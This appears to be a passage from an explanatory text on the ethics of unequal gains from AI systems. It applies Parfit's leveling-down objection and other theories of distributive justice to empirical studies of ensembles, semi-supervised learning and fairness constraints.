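| Gap closes, nobody gains | 40 | 40 | 0 | 1.0 |

Economists call the change to 45 and 80 a *Pareto improvement* because at least one group gains and none loses. The change to 40 and 40 is *leveling down*, which narrows a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

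### The leveling-down objection

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument against valuing equality for its own sake. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1991) directed it at those he called telic egalitarians, who believe it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. The argument has five steps.

1. If inequality is bad in itself, then its disappearance must make things better in at least one respect, however it comes about.
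2. A natural disaster could take away group B's advantage, so that B falls from 60 to 40 while A stays at 40.
3. The inequality has then disappeared, so a telic egalitarian must accept that the disaster made things better in one respect.
4. But the disaster was worse for group B and better for no one, and it seems absurd that such a change could be better in any respect.
5. Inequality is therefore not bad in itself.

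In Parfit's harsher version, someone blinds all sighted people without helping the blind. A telic egalitarian who thinks natural inequalities are bad has to accept that the result is good in one respect.

Egalitarians often answer that they would never support such a policy. They value well-being as well as equality, and they think the loss of sight matters far more than the gain in equality. This does not answer Parfit, who claims that nothing about the result is good. Parfit (2012) later insisted that a moral theory must reach the right overall verdict and also be plausible about which facts can make an outcome better or worse.

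Step 4 seems to rely on the general premise that an outcome cannot be worse in any respect if it is worse for no one, or better in any respect if it is better for no one. If that premise is true, the wider gap also cannot count against the change when group A rises to 45 and group B to 80, because nobody is worse off.

An egalitarian might reply that the gap itself is bad for group A. Parfit thinks this confuses two comparisons. It is bad for people in group A that they are not at 80. But if they don't know about group B and aren't affected by it, they would gain nothing if B were at 45 too.

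Parfit doubted the premise. People who believe in retribution think it is bad if a murderer escapes punishment, even when punishing him would do no one any good. Parfit rejected retribution, but not because it helps nobody. He concluded that the premise has less force than the objection it is meant to support, and he judged that objection strong but not decisive.

Egalitarians can avoid the objection by adopting what Parfit calls the deontic view, that inequality is unjust only when someone wrongly produces or maintains it. They then have a reason to raise group A and none to lower group B. But the view may give us no reason to correct an inequality that nobody caused, such as when wind blows more food to one person than to another. This weakness matters less for software, since a company that releases an update has chosen what to distribute.

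### Temkin's attack on the premise

The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts the conclusion that Parfit's readers are supposed to find absurd. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he argues that the objection gets much of its force from the premise he calls "the Slogan", which he thinks is false.

He first uses a puzzle that Parfit made famous. A generation can have children immediately and use up natural resources, or wait a few years, conserve resources, and have children who will live much better. Children conceived at different times are different people, so the children born into the depleted world would not have existed under the other policy, and depletion does not make them worse off. Their parents gain, so the depleting policy is worse for no one, yet most people think it is the worse policy.

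A defender of the premise can restrict it to choices that do not affect who comes to exist. Most software decisions are of this kind, so the puzzle alone gives little support to an egalitarian who objects to an unequal update.

Temkin's other example involves the same people before and after the change. It starts with an afterlife in which saints fare well and sinners fare badly, as each group deserves. The sinners then become better off than the saints, whose lives stay the same. The change makes no one worse off, but many people would find something bad about mass murderers faring better than saints.

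The philosopher John Broome replied that the change is worse for someone, because the saints now suffer an injustice. Temkin asks us to suppose that the saints never learn of it, or are so saintly that they are pleased for the sinners. He also imagines a world with no saints, where sinners fare far better than they deserve. If that is unjust, the injustice can hardly be bad for the sinners. Broome answered that justice only requires sinners to fare worse than saints, so a world with only sinners contains no injustice, however happy they are. Temkin objects that, on this view, a world of wretched lives would be perfectly just as long as decent people were a little less wretched than thugs.

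One could defend the premise by stipulating that injustice is always bad for someone, even if it doesn't change that person's experience. But an egalitarian could then stipulate the same about inequality, and the premise would no longer count against equality.

Temkin also borrows an argument from Ingmar Persson against *prioritarians*, who believe that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. If we can give 10 units to either someone at 40 or someone at 60, a prioritarian thinks that helping the person at 40 does more good, even though the benefit is the same size. Prioritarians therefore also believe that an outcome's value depends on more than how much it benefits people. This is a fair point about the spirit of the premise, but a prioritarian can still consistently say that leveling down has nothing in its favour.

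Temkin shows that the premise is not obvious enough to decide the argument, but he does not show that equality can matter when it benefits no one. Someone who believes in desert could accept his view of saints and sinners and still see nothing good in blinding the sighted. Temkin says he does not understand that position, but it seems coherent. He writes that equality is not all that matters, "But it matters some," and in the end he reports his own judgement that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some are.

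### Six theories applied to the same numbers

The main theories of distributive justice disagree about both changes.

| View | From 40 and 60 to 45 and 80 | From 40 and 60 to 40 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarianism | Worse | Better |
| Pluralist egalitarianism | Worse in one respect, usually better overall | Better in one respect, usually worse overall |
| Prioritarianism | Better | Worse |
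| Sufficientarianism, if 50 is enough | Better, if progress toward 50 counts | Worse |
| Rawls's difference principle | Better | Worse, on Parfit's reading |
| Relational egalitarianism | Depends on power and status | Depends on power and status |

Strict egalitarians care only about equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* describes a version of this view that would give every member of society equal material goods. Few philosophers would defend leveling down for the sake of equality alone. However, critics charge that fairness criteria in machine learning are strictly egalitarian by default, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) connects these criteria with the leveling-down objection.

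Pluralist egalitarians weigh equality against well-being. Parfit divides them into Strong egalitarians, who think a wider gap can make things worse overall even if everyone gains, and Moderates, who think it never does. He defends the Moderate view against the worry that it gives equality no real weight. When nobody loses, a gap can only become much wider if the better-off gain a great deal, so the loss of equality and the gain in well-being grow together. When someone loses, Moderates can favor equality. They might prefer everyone having a well-being level of 100 to half having 70 and half having 200, although the winners would gain more than three times what the losers lost.

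Pluralists also have to decide how to measure the gap. Temkin compares a society where some people are at 20 and others at 10 with one where some are at 2,000 and others at 1,000. He thinks it hard to deny that the richer society is more unequal, because the gap is 1,000 instead of 10. But the ratio is 2 in both, so an egalitarian who measured inequality by ratios would find them equally unequal. Prioritarians can ignore this dispute because they are not measuring inequality.

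Parfit explains prioritarianism by comparing well-being to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if no one were lower down. In the same way, a benefit to group A matters more because A is at 40, and it would matter just as much if group B did not exist.

Sufficientarians, such as the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, think what matters is whether people have enough. If 50 is enough, the unequal improvement brings group A closer to having enough but still leaves it short. A sufficientarian who only counted how many people had enough would see no improvement. Leveling down would push group B below 50 as well. If 30 were enough, everyone would have enough in all three cases, and a sufficientarian would have no reason to prefer one over another.

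The American philosopher John Rawls proposed the *difference principle*, under which inequalities in the basic institutions of society should benefit its least advantaged members. It favours the change to 45 and 80, because the worst-off group gains 5 units. Parfit finds three incompatible answers in Rawls's book to the choice between 40 for both and 40 and 60. In one passage, Rawls prefers the equal distribution unless an unequal one makes both people better off. In a diagram, he treats the two outcomes as equally good. Elsewhere, he says his principle is compatible with efficiency, which implies that 40 and 60 is better. Parfit takes this to be Rawls's real view. Rawls asks which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and such people would have no reason to give up a chance of being at 60.

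Relational egalitarians, such as Elizabeth Anderson, want people to live as equals, without some dominating others or treating them as inferiors. They need to know what group B can do with its 80 units before judging the change. In Parfit's "Divided World," half of humanity is at 100 and half at 200, on continents that have never been in contact. A telic egalitarian, who values equality in itself, could prefer a world with everyone at 140, but a relational egalitarian would have no objection to the divided world because its two halves have no relations.

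So a prioritarian or a follower of Rawls should not mind a wider gap as such if everyone gains. But "everyone gains" compares an update with the past, and a developer usually has other options. Suppose the developer could have produced 55 for group A and 65 for group B instead of 45 and 80. Total well-being would be 5 units lower, but group A would be 10 units better off. The difference principle favours 55 and 65. So does prioritarianism, if a unit for group A counts more than 1.5 times as much as a unit for group B. Parfit writes that prioritarians regret that people are "worse off than they might have been". For them, a widening gap is a reason to check whether the developer passed over an option that would have done more for the worse-off group.

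Applying these theories to AI also requires looking at individuals, not just group averages. A group with an average of 80 may include someone at 10. A prioritarian who cares about individuals would want to help that person first, whatever their group, but an auditor who compared only the averages would not notice them.

### When a gap makes people worse off

The objection to telic egalitarianism leaves out every effect that inequality has on people, and in practice those effects are often the main reason to worry about it. Parfit mentions that being worse off than others may put a person in their power, make her envious, or undermine her self-respect. Anyone who cares how well off people are can object to a gap for these reasons without believing equality is good in itself.

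Some goods also depend directly on rank. Economists call these *positional goods*. A job is one example, because an employer compares applicants with each other. Suppose 1,000 native speakers and 1,000 second-language speakers apply for 400 jobs, and the employer hires those with the best cover letters. In each group, the letters' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average score is 50 for native speakers and 45 for second-language speakers. The employer will hire about 27% of the native speakers and 13% of the second-language speakers.

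Now suppose they all use an AI writing assistant, which adds 15 points to every native speaker's score and 10 points to every second-language speaker's. Every letter is better, but there are still only 400 jobs. The proportion of second-language speakers who get a job falls from 13% to about 7%.

The gap in writing quality has lowered the group's level of employment, so not everyone gained. A prioritarian would object as readily as an egalitarian. Measuring progress by the quality of the letters was a mistake, because the applicants wanted jobs.

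In many uses of AI, people are not competing with each other. If automatic captions improve for some viewers, other viewers' captions are still as useful as before. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast between hiring, where candidates compete for one position, and bail, where a decision about one defendant does not directly affect another.

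Even without direct competition, a gap can harm people because of how others respond to it. If the airport's gates work almost perfectly for group B, the airport may close most of its staffed desks. Travellers in group A would then face fewer wrongful rejections than before, but each rejection might make them miss a flight. A gap can also shift power in a negotiation. A landlord and a tenant may both get better legal advice from AI, but if the landlord's advice improves much more, the tenant may end up with a worse lease.

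### How a graph can change people's verdicts

Parfit and Temkin both argue partly from what people find hard to believe, so it is useful to know what people believe. Experiments can show how common an intuition is and whether people still hold it when the case is presented differently, but they cannot show that the intuition is correct.

In *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, Harper, King and Young (2013) tested whether people judge inequality differently depending on whether they see a ratio or a difference. They showed 40 students at McGill University death rates from fictional diseases in two populations, before and after a health programme. Death rates fell in both populations in every scenario. The students first saw only the death rates and said whether inequality had increased, decreased or stayed the same. They then answered again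 after seeing an additional graph of either the difference or the ratio, chosen at random.

Each scenario came in two versions, with a larger and a smaller change, so the percentages below come from 40 answers by 20 students.

| Trend | Answer | Before and after seeing the difference | Before and after seeing the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference fell, ratio rose | Inequality increased | 32.5% → 25% | 35% → 70% |
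| Difference constant, ratio rose | Inequality increased | 35% → 35% | 30% → 65% |
| Difference fell, ratio constant | Inequality stayed the same | 42.5% → 32.5% | 42.5% → 82.5% |

When the difference and the ratio moved in the same direction, the choice of graph had no detectable effect. When they moved in opposite directions, the ratio graph changed many students' minds and the difference graph changed few, partly because most students were already judging by differences. When students saw only death rates, and the difference fell while the ratio rose, about 59% said that inequality had decreased.

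When the difference fell and the ratio rose, seeing the ratio graph also lowered students' ratings of the programme's success in reducing inequality by 0.9 points on a seven-point scale.

The students could always see the death rates, so the experiment does not show how people respond to a ratio or a difference alone, when the effect might well be larger. The sample was small, and university students may be better with numbers than most people. Still, the students could have worked out everything in the ratio graph for themselves. A company or campaigner could probably influence opinion about an AI system in the same way, by choosing which accurate graph to publish.

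### Lay judgements of gaps in AI systems

Recent studies of AI have mostly asked people about gaps at a single moment, rather than about a gap that widens while everyone gains.

*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether people want to close a gap. Respondents rated the fairness of hypothetical systems for detecting cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one question, a model trained only on Race A is 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B is 78% accurate. Respondents then rated three final systems: one with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one with 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

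When the separately trained models differed in accuracy, respondents gave their highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. They rated it clearly above the system that equalized accuracy at the average, but only weakly above the one that equalized at the higher level. Respondents preferred equal systems when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no information about those models.

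Few, if any, theories of justice support this preference. A system with 88% accuracy for both races is equal, and it is better for Race B and no worse for Race A than a system with 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B. Egalitarians, prioritarians and followers of Rawls should all choose it. Tong and colleagues suggest that respondents treated the accuracy of the separate models as a baseline and judged the final system by whether it matched that baseline. Respondents may also have doubted that a single system could do so much better for Race B.

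The reason for the gap seemed to matter too. When Race A had more training data and higher accuracy, respondents showed no significant preference among the three systems. When Race A had more data but lower accuracy, they more clearly preferred to keep the gap, perhaps because they thought cancer was harder to detect in Race A. This distinction seems sensible, since a developer can often fix a shortage of data.

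These results come from an unusual group that Tong and colleagues recruited mainly through university mailing lists and data-science groups between November 2023 and January 2024. Of the 380 people who started the survey, they kept the 85 who finished it and passed checks for attention and consistency.

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States about automated decisions in hiring, mortgages, prison sentencing and medical insurance. Some participants faced a choice closer to leveling down, among systems that ranged from strongly biased but otherwise correct to unbiased but highly incorrect. Preferences depended heavily on the scenario. Across the study, which also covered trade-offs with privacy and security, participants were willing to accept bias to get the outcomes they wanted.

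People who accept bias for the sake of other goals are not strict egalitarians, but the finding does little to distinguish between the other theories, because a highly incorrect system could hurt everyone. Participants tended to see unfair outcomes as failures of accuracy, so they may not have treated fairness and accuracy as separate. The wording may also have made bias seem less serious. The biased system favoured brunettes, whom most people don't think of as privileged, and it was described as correct apart from the bias, as though the people it disfavoured still received correct decisions.

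In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) found that people tolerated gaps much less when they set their own limits. In sessions of nearly two hours, participants without AI expertise examined a program that rated people's credit as good or bad. They chose which characteristics to protect, how to measure fairness for each, and how much unfairness to accept. The analysis covers 26 participants.

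None of them chose demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. They most often chose *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a person's result stay the same when only one characteristic, such as age, changes. For the most common pairings of a characteristic with an existing measure, the average limits on unfairness were between about 3% and 6%.

Luo and colleagues describe these limits as stricter than two standards that experts use, a 20% deviation in legal tests and a 10% difference between groups. The comparison is rough because the legal test uses a ratio. Selection rates of 10% and 8% differ by only 2 percentage points, but their ratio is 0.8, a 20% deviation from equality. Participants also did not have to say how much accuracy they would give up to meet their limits. Someone can want a gap below 5% and still oppose making the system worse for one group to achieve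 it.

Lima and colleagues asked whether people would accept an algorithm that deliberately favoured a disadvantaged group. In two experiments, a total of 1,193 participants read about an algorithm that helped decide whom to interview for a job or release on bail. Depending on the version, the algorithm favoured historically marginalized groups, favoured privileged groups, or treated everyone equally. A control group was not told how the algorithm treated different groups.

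People of all political leanings and identities approved of equal treatment and condemned favouring the privileged, but they disagreed about favouring the marginalized. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated it as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as badly as favouring the privileged. In the bail experiment, racial minorities and the dominant racial group split the same way.

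Lima and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to different beliefs about which groups, if any, are marginalized. Two people who both want to prioritize the worst-off could therefore disagree about an algorithm because they disagree about who the worst-off are. Some participants read an explanation of how hiring or bail decisions had treated certain groups unjustly, but it did not change their opinions of algorithms that favoured those groups.

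## Training methods that help some groups more than others

Researchers can test whether a training method that improves an AI system overall also widens the gap between groups. They train the system with and without the method, keep everything else the same, and compare how much each group gains. Engineers developed most of these methods to raise overall accuracy, with no particular group in mind.

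One such method is *pretraining*. A developer starts with a neural network (a program that learns from examples) that has already learned from a large collection of general photographs, instead of training one from scratch. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares the two approaches on seven datasets. Pretraining raised overall performance without harming any group and particularly helped the worst-off groups, but the gaps between groups did not consistently narrow.

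### Deep ensembles

A *deep ensemble* averages the outputs of several networks trained separately on the same data. The networks start from different random settings, so they make partly different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them out.

Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, measured which groups gain from ensembles. They trained 1,000 networks, enough to build five ensembles of ten for each combination of five network designs and four prediction tasks. For three of the tasks, the networks learned to judge a person's age (under 40 or not), gender or race (white or not) from FairFace, a collection of about 108,000 photographs of faces. The researchers tested them on other FairFace photographs and on UTKFace, a separate collection. For the fourth task, networks learned to recognize chest X-rays with no sign of disease,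 using the CheXpert collection.

Schweighofer and colleagues then compared groups by age, gender and race, leaving out whichever attribute the network was predicting. This gave 15 comparisons. The table shows six of them for one network design, with the average single network's result first and the ensemble's second. The last column averages the differences in true positive rates and false positive rates.

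| Photographs and task | Groups compared | Overall accuracy | Difference in selection rates | Difference in true positive rates | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, age | Men and women | 79.4% → 81.6% | 17.3 → 19.4 | 15.3 → 17.1 | 11.3 → 12.9 |
| FairFace, age | White and non-white | 79.4% → 81.6% | 10.7 → 11.6 | 5.8 → 7.0 | 7.2 → 7.9 |
| FairFace, gender | Younger and older | 89.9% → 91.3% | 14.2 → 14.2 | 11.4 → 10.7 | 6.8 → 6.4 |
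| UTKFace, age | Men and women | 78.2% → 79.6% | 29.6 → 31.3 | 24.0 → 25.5 | 19.5 → 20.7 |
| UTKFace, race | Younger and older | 82.2% → 84.3% | 11.8 → 13.2 | 7.3 → 8.0 | 4.3 → 4.3 |
| UTKFace, gender | Younger and older | 91.6% → 92.6% | 18.0 → 18.1 | 8.7 → 8.1 | 5.6 → 5.2 |

Ensembles were always more accurate overall, by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points on faces. The largest changes in the gaps between groups were increases, but the differences in error rates between younger and older people narrowed slightly when the networks classified gender. On chest X-rays, ensembles helped less, and the difference in true positive rates between younger and older patients rose from 17.4 to 18.2 points.

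An appendix to the study shows that accuracy rose significantly for both groups in every comparison, which higher overall accuracy alone would not establish. No group had a significant fall in its true positive rate or a significant rise in its false positive rate. Ensembling was therefore a Pareto improvement at the group level, though it often widened a gap between groups. Individuals could still be worse off, because an ensemble sometimes misclassifies a face that a single network would have classified correctly.

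The comparison of men and women in the first row is the clearest case. Ensembling raised men's true positive rate and left women's unchanged, so men's rate of missed positives fell while women's stayed the same. Women therefore became worse off relative to men, as measured by both the difference and the ratio between these rates.

False positives fell for both sexes, but more for women. The table's figures imply that the gap in false positive rates grew from about 7 points to about 9, which could only happen if women already had the lower rate. Each sex therefore increased its advantage on the type of error where it already did better. Schweighofer and colleagues call men the advantaged group, but which group is advantaged depends on which type of error matters more.

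### Why averaging helps one group more

Averaging can help only when the networks disagree. Suppose three networks each judge 80% of faces correctly in both group A and group B, and the ensemble takes a majority vote. In group A, all three fail on the same faces, so the ensemble is still right 80% of the time. In group B, their mistakes are independent, so the ensemble is right about 90% of the time. The ensemble creates a gap of about 10 points, although neither group is worse off.

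Schweighofer and colleagues measure disagreement by looking at the probability that each network assigns to the correct answer:

diversity = log(average probability) − average of log(probability).

They average this over all the test images in a group. If two networks both assign 60% to the correct answer, diversity is zero. If one assigns 90% and the other 30%, the average is still 60%, but diversity is 0.14. Diversity differed substantially between the groups in the tasks where ensembling changed a gap, but differed little in the tasks where it didn't.

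That is only a correlation, so they also built an artificial test in which networks had to tell T-shirts from shirts. Each example contained two pictures. The second picture was random noise for one group, and for the other it was another garment of the same type blended with varying amounts of noise.

| Second garment's share of the blend | Accuracy gained from ensembling | Change in the difference in true positive rates |
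|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 points | −0.4 points |
| 20% | 1.7 points | +1.4 points |
| 40% | 2.5 points | +3.7 points |
| 100% | 3.0 points | +5.5 points |

As the second garment became clearer, the networks disagreed more about that group and ensembling widened the gap more. This supports the explanation, but a clearer second garment also gives a network more information, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of better data about one group.

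### Changing the cutoffs afterwards

A developer can undo much of the widening without retraining. A network gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and usually labels it positive if the score is above 0.5. Lowering this cutoff for one group raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate.

Schweighofer and colleagues chose a separate cutoff for each group. In the first row of the table, this reduced the ensemble's difference in true positive rates between men and women from 17.1 points to 15.7, almost back to the level of a single network. Accuracy rose slightly, to 81.8%.

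The adjustment suits ensembles because their scores are better *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the images with a score of 0.7 are positive. For ensembles, each group had a clear best cutoff that changed little when the researchers repeated the training. For single networks, any cutoff between 0.2 and 0.8 gave similar accuracy, and the best one varied widely between repetitions.

The method has limits. When the researchers chose cutoffs on FairFace to reduce gaps to 5 points and applied them to UTKFace, the difference in selection rates between younger and older people in the gender task fell only from 18.1 points to 11.7. *OxEnsemble* (2025) notes that separate cutoffs also require a label for each person's group, which an image does not contain. Schweighofer and colleagues report only overall accuracy after the adjustment, so accuracy could have fallen for one group, a risk common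 to methods designed to reduce gaps.

### Why an earlier study found ensembles fair

Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, concluded that ensembling makes networks fairer. Most of their groups were categories of object rather than people. They trained networks to sort photographs into many categories, picked the ten categories that a single network recognized best and the ten it recognized worst, and tracked both sets as they added networks to the ensemble.

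In one typical case, an ensemble of 20 models raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.4% on the best categories and from 20.6% to 27.3% on the worst. The difference in accuracy narrowed in all 12 combinations of network design and dataset that Ko and colleagues report. But they compared the groups by how many times more accurate each became, which makes gains look large for a group that starts near zero. The ratio of the worst categories' error rate to the best categories' error rate, calculated from the same figures, rose in 9 of the 12 combinations, including from 5.2 to 5.8 in the case above.

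Some of the narrowing may also be an artefact, because a category can rank among a network's worst ten partly by chance and would then improve with almost any other network.

Ko and colleagues ran one large test on photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up less than 1% of the dataset. An ensemble raised accuracy in recognizing them as blond from 9.4% to 21.8%, while overall accuracy rose from 92.0% to 94.0%. This is a real gain, although the ensemble still mislabelled 78% of blond men.

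In both studies, averaging helps a group more when the networks disagree more about it. In one of Ko and colleagues' tests, pairs of networks disagreed about 33% of images in the worst categories and 9% in the best, so averaging had more to correct in the worst ones. Disagreement tends to be higher in the worse-off group when categories are sorted by accuracy, but not when people are sorted by age, gender or race. Averaging can therefore help either the better-off or the worse-off demographic group more.

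Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, compared results for men and women and again found that ensembles could narrow gaps. On the celebrity photographs, ensembling raised accuracy by 1.5 points for men, who had the lower accuracy, and by 0.7 points for women. On chest X-rays, performance was initially worse for women but improved enough to exceed performance for men. The gap was smallest with three networks and widened in women's favour when more were added, so developers cannot assume that a larger ensemble is fairer.

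These are favourable conditions, because Claucich and colleagues chose the mix of men and women in the training data that produced the smallest gap. For the celebrity photographs, that mix was 80% men. An equal mix produced a larger gap because the task was harder for photographs of men, so the model needed more of them.

### Learning from a program's own guesses

An older finding is that *semi-supervised learning* can help some groups more than others. Developers use this method when they have many examples but few labels. A program first learns from the labelled examples, then predicts labels for the rest and trains on those predictions. If the predicted labels are 90% correct for one group and 50% correct for another, the second group's extra data will contain many more mistakes, and training on it may make the program worse for that group.

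Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, measured how much each group benefits from this by a *benefit ratio*:

benefit ratio = (accuracy with guessed labels − accuracy before) ÷ (accuracy with full labels − accuracy before).

The denominator of the benefit ratio is the most that the group could have gained. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 66% for group A and from 80% to 88% for group B, and either group would reach 90% with full labels. The benefit ratio is 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B, even though A gained twice as many percentage points and the gap between them fell from 30 points to 22. A higher benefit ratio for the "rich" group therefore does not mean that the gap widened.

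Zhu and colleagues found that categories of images and text with higher initial accuracy tended to have higher benefit ratios. They also tested a program that labelled online comments as toxic or harmless, and grouped the comments by the race of the people mentioned in them. With 400 labelled comments, three of the eight groups had negative benefit ratios, meaning the program became less accurate for them. The lowest ratio, −14%, was for harmless comments mentioning Latino people. When the researchers balanced the groups and doubled the number of labelled comments, all eight ratios were positive.

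The results for individual groups are uncertain. The smallest group had only 282 comments in the original data, with about a tenth set aside for testing, so a few comments could change its ratio considerably.

Later work found that the groups with the highest initial accuracy do not always gain the most. Zhu and colleagues' theory assumed that a program guesses the labels only once, which they recognized as a worst case. *Enhancing CLIP with CLIP* (2023) describes tests in which an image-recognition model revised its guesses repeatedly. Accuracy rose on the categories that the model had recognized poorly, and stayed the same or fell on those it had recognized well. Another training approach in the study still favoured the strong categories.

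*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that in language models trained repeatedly on machine-written text, gaps between demographic groups widened before standard measures of language performance became much worse. A developer who watched only those measures would have noticed the widening gaps late.

### Gaps that emerge during a training run

A gap can also open while a single model is training. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (2025) follows Pythia-6.9b, an openly available language model, on a task of predicting a person's gender. As training went on, the model became better at predicting "male" than "female", and more confident about it. Stopping training early would have made the model 92.5% fairer on the study's measure, but the model would have missed anything useful it learned afterwards.

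Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, compared two groups of test questions rather than groups of people. The gap between the two was absent early in training and averaged 7.3 points by the end. The researchers scored 16,239 multiple-choice questions on science, general knowledge and common sense using eight language models, each trained on web pages collected in a different year between 2017 and 2024. A question counted as stable if it and its correct answer were about equally predictable for all eight models, and as variable if predictability changed from year to year.

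Su and colleagues then tested six other language models at several points in their training, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. Early in training, scores averaged 0.8 points lower on the most variable third of questions than on the most stable third, a difference that could easily be chance. By the end of training, scores were higher on the variable third in 34 of 36 combinations of model and test. The early average covers only four of the six models, so it is not strictly comparable with the final results.

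Much of this gap reflects how difficult the questions were. It shrank to 3.7 points when Su and colleagues adjusted for how predictable each question was on average, and to 1.4 when they also adjusted for how well the eight yearly models answered it. They had only one training run for each model, so they could not tell how much the gap would vary between runs.

The study shows that a rising average can hide different rates of learning. It is not evidence that language models serve some people increasingly better than others unless someone shows that the two kinds of question matter to different people.

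### Cause and use

The ensemble experiments give strong evidence that combining networks changed the gaps between groups. Schweighofer and colleagues tested the same networks separately and together on the same images, so new data or a new network design cannot explain the change. A comparison of two released products can rarely rule out these explanations, because companies tend to change several things at once. The two studies of language models during training show when a gap appeared more clearly than why.

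None of these experiments followed anyone who used the systems. Misjudging someone's age matters little in a photo album but could matter a great deal if a shop used the software to decide who may buy alcohol.

The effect of a gap can depend on how people use the result. In the chest X-ray task, the label was "no finding", so a true positive is presumably a healthy patient whom the program correctly clears. The gap that widened between younger and older patients therefore concerns healthy people whom the program flags unnecessarily. Clearing a sick patient is the more dangerous mistake, and judging from the reported figures, the age difference in that error stayed at just under 3 points. The wider gap might mean little more than some extra checking in a hospital where a radiologist reads every scan, but it would place a growing relative burden on one age group if flagged patients had to wait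 weeks for another scan.

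## Fairness constraints and leveling down

The training methods described so far changed the gaps between groups by accident, but some methods narrow them on purpose. A *fairness constraint* requires some rate, such as the true positive rate, to be equal or nearly equal across groups. Imposing one may make the model work better for the group it used to serve worst. It may also make the model work worse for the other group, or for everyone, and in those cases Parfit's objection to leveling down applies to a real model.

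### A cancer-screening example

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, imagine a program that predicts patients' risk of lung cancer so that a hospital can monitor those at high risk. The program flags a smaller fraction of future cancers in Black patients than in white patients. This fraction is called *recall*, or the true positive rate.

Suppose the hospital screens 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients, and 100 in each group will develop cancer. These numbers are invented for illustration.

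| | Black patients: cancers flagged | Black patients: false alarms | White patients: cancers flagged | White patients: false alarms | Difference in recall | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 60 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 20 points | 93.0% |
| Flag more Black patients | 70 | 52 | 80 | 40 | 10 points | 92.9% |
| Then level down | 70 | 52 | 70 | 36 | 0 points | 92.6% |
| Or level up | 80 | 92 | 80 | 40 | 0 points | 91.4% |

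The developer first relabels 22 Black patients as high-risk, choosing those whom the program was least sure about calling low-risk. Ten of them will develop cancer and 12 will not. Accuracy falls slightly, but the change is worthwhile because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan.

That leaves a difference of 10 points. The developer can close it by relabelling 14 white patients as low-risk, but 10 of them will develop cancer, and no Black patient benefits. The developer can instead keep relabelling Black patients as high-risk, but the program rates the remaining ones as lower-risk than those already relabelled, so finding 10 more cancers brings 40 more false alarms.

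Both options reduce the difference in recall to zero, so a developer who looks only at the gap cannot tell them apart. One who also looks at accuracy will choose to level down. Leveling down misses 20 more cancers than leveling up but produces 44 fewer false alarms, so it is better only if a missed cancer is less than 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

Mittelstadt and colleagues think this problem is inherent in how researchers use fairness criteria. As the lending example showed, equal opportunity does not specify how high the shared rate should be, so developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the criterion. Changing a prediction reduces accuracy least where the prediction is least certain, and both groups include uncertain cases. The most accurate way to equalize the rates therefore tends to be to raise the rate in one group and lower it in the other. Mittelstadt and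 colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that this strategy is optimal when a model's scores are well calibrated.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran the introductory example code of Fairlearn, a popular open-source fairness toolkit, on a standard set of income records. They enforced three criteria in turn, and each time the rate rose for one sex and fell for the other. One group's loss might have been necessary for the other's gain, so this does not prove that the toolkit levels down. Standard fairness reports make this hard to check because they give only the difference between the two groups' rates. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept using that difference as a warning sign but object to using it as a target.

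The example assumes that the hospital can monitor as many people as the program flags. If it had room for only 220, the number the original program flagged, monitoring more Black patients would mean monitoring fewer white patients. The monitoring that white patients lost would then go to Black patients, which is easier to defend.

### Objections and possible justifications

Mittelstadt and colleagues mainly object that leveling down harms people for no reason when performance is valuable in itself. If a program fails to detect a white patient's cancer, that patient is just as ill even if the program is equally bad at detecting cancer in Black patients.

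They also argue that leveling down can insult the people it is supposed to help. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. The closure took pools away from white residents without giving Black residents any, and it showed that the city would rather have no pools than shared ones. This objection seems weaker for software, where leveling down usually happens because nobody checked for it. It would apply to a company that knew how to improve its product for a minority but chose to degrade it for the majority because that was cheaper.

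Their third objection is that leveling down wastes an opportunity, because once the gap is zero, the hospital has less reason to collect better data on Black patients or improve their access to care. They also point out that most theories of distributive justice reject leveling down, and that the researchers who practise it seldom say which theory they hold.

Leveling down has several possible justifications. A strict egalitarian can accept it, as can a developer who must obey a law that requires strict equality. Taking away an advantage can also be reasonable when it is part of what holds others back. For example, a college that spends lavishly on men's sports and cannot afford to spend as much on women's may have to cut the men's budget to reach a fair baseline.

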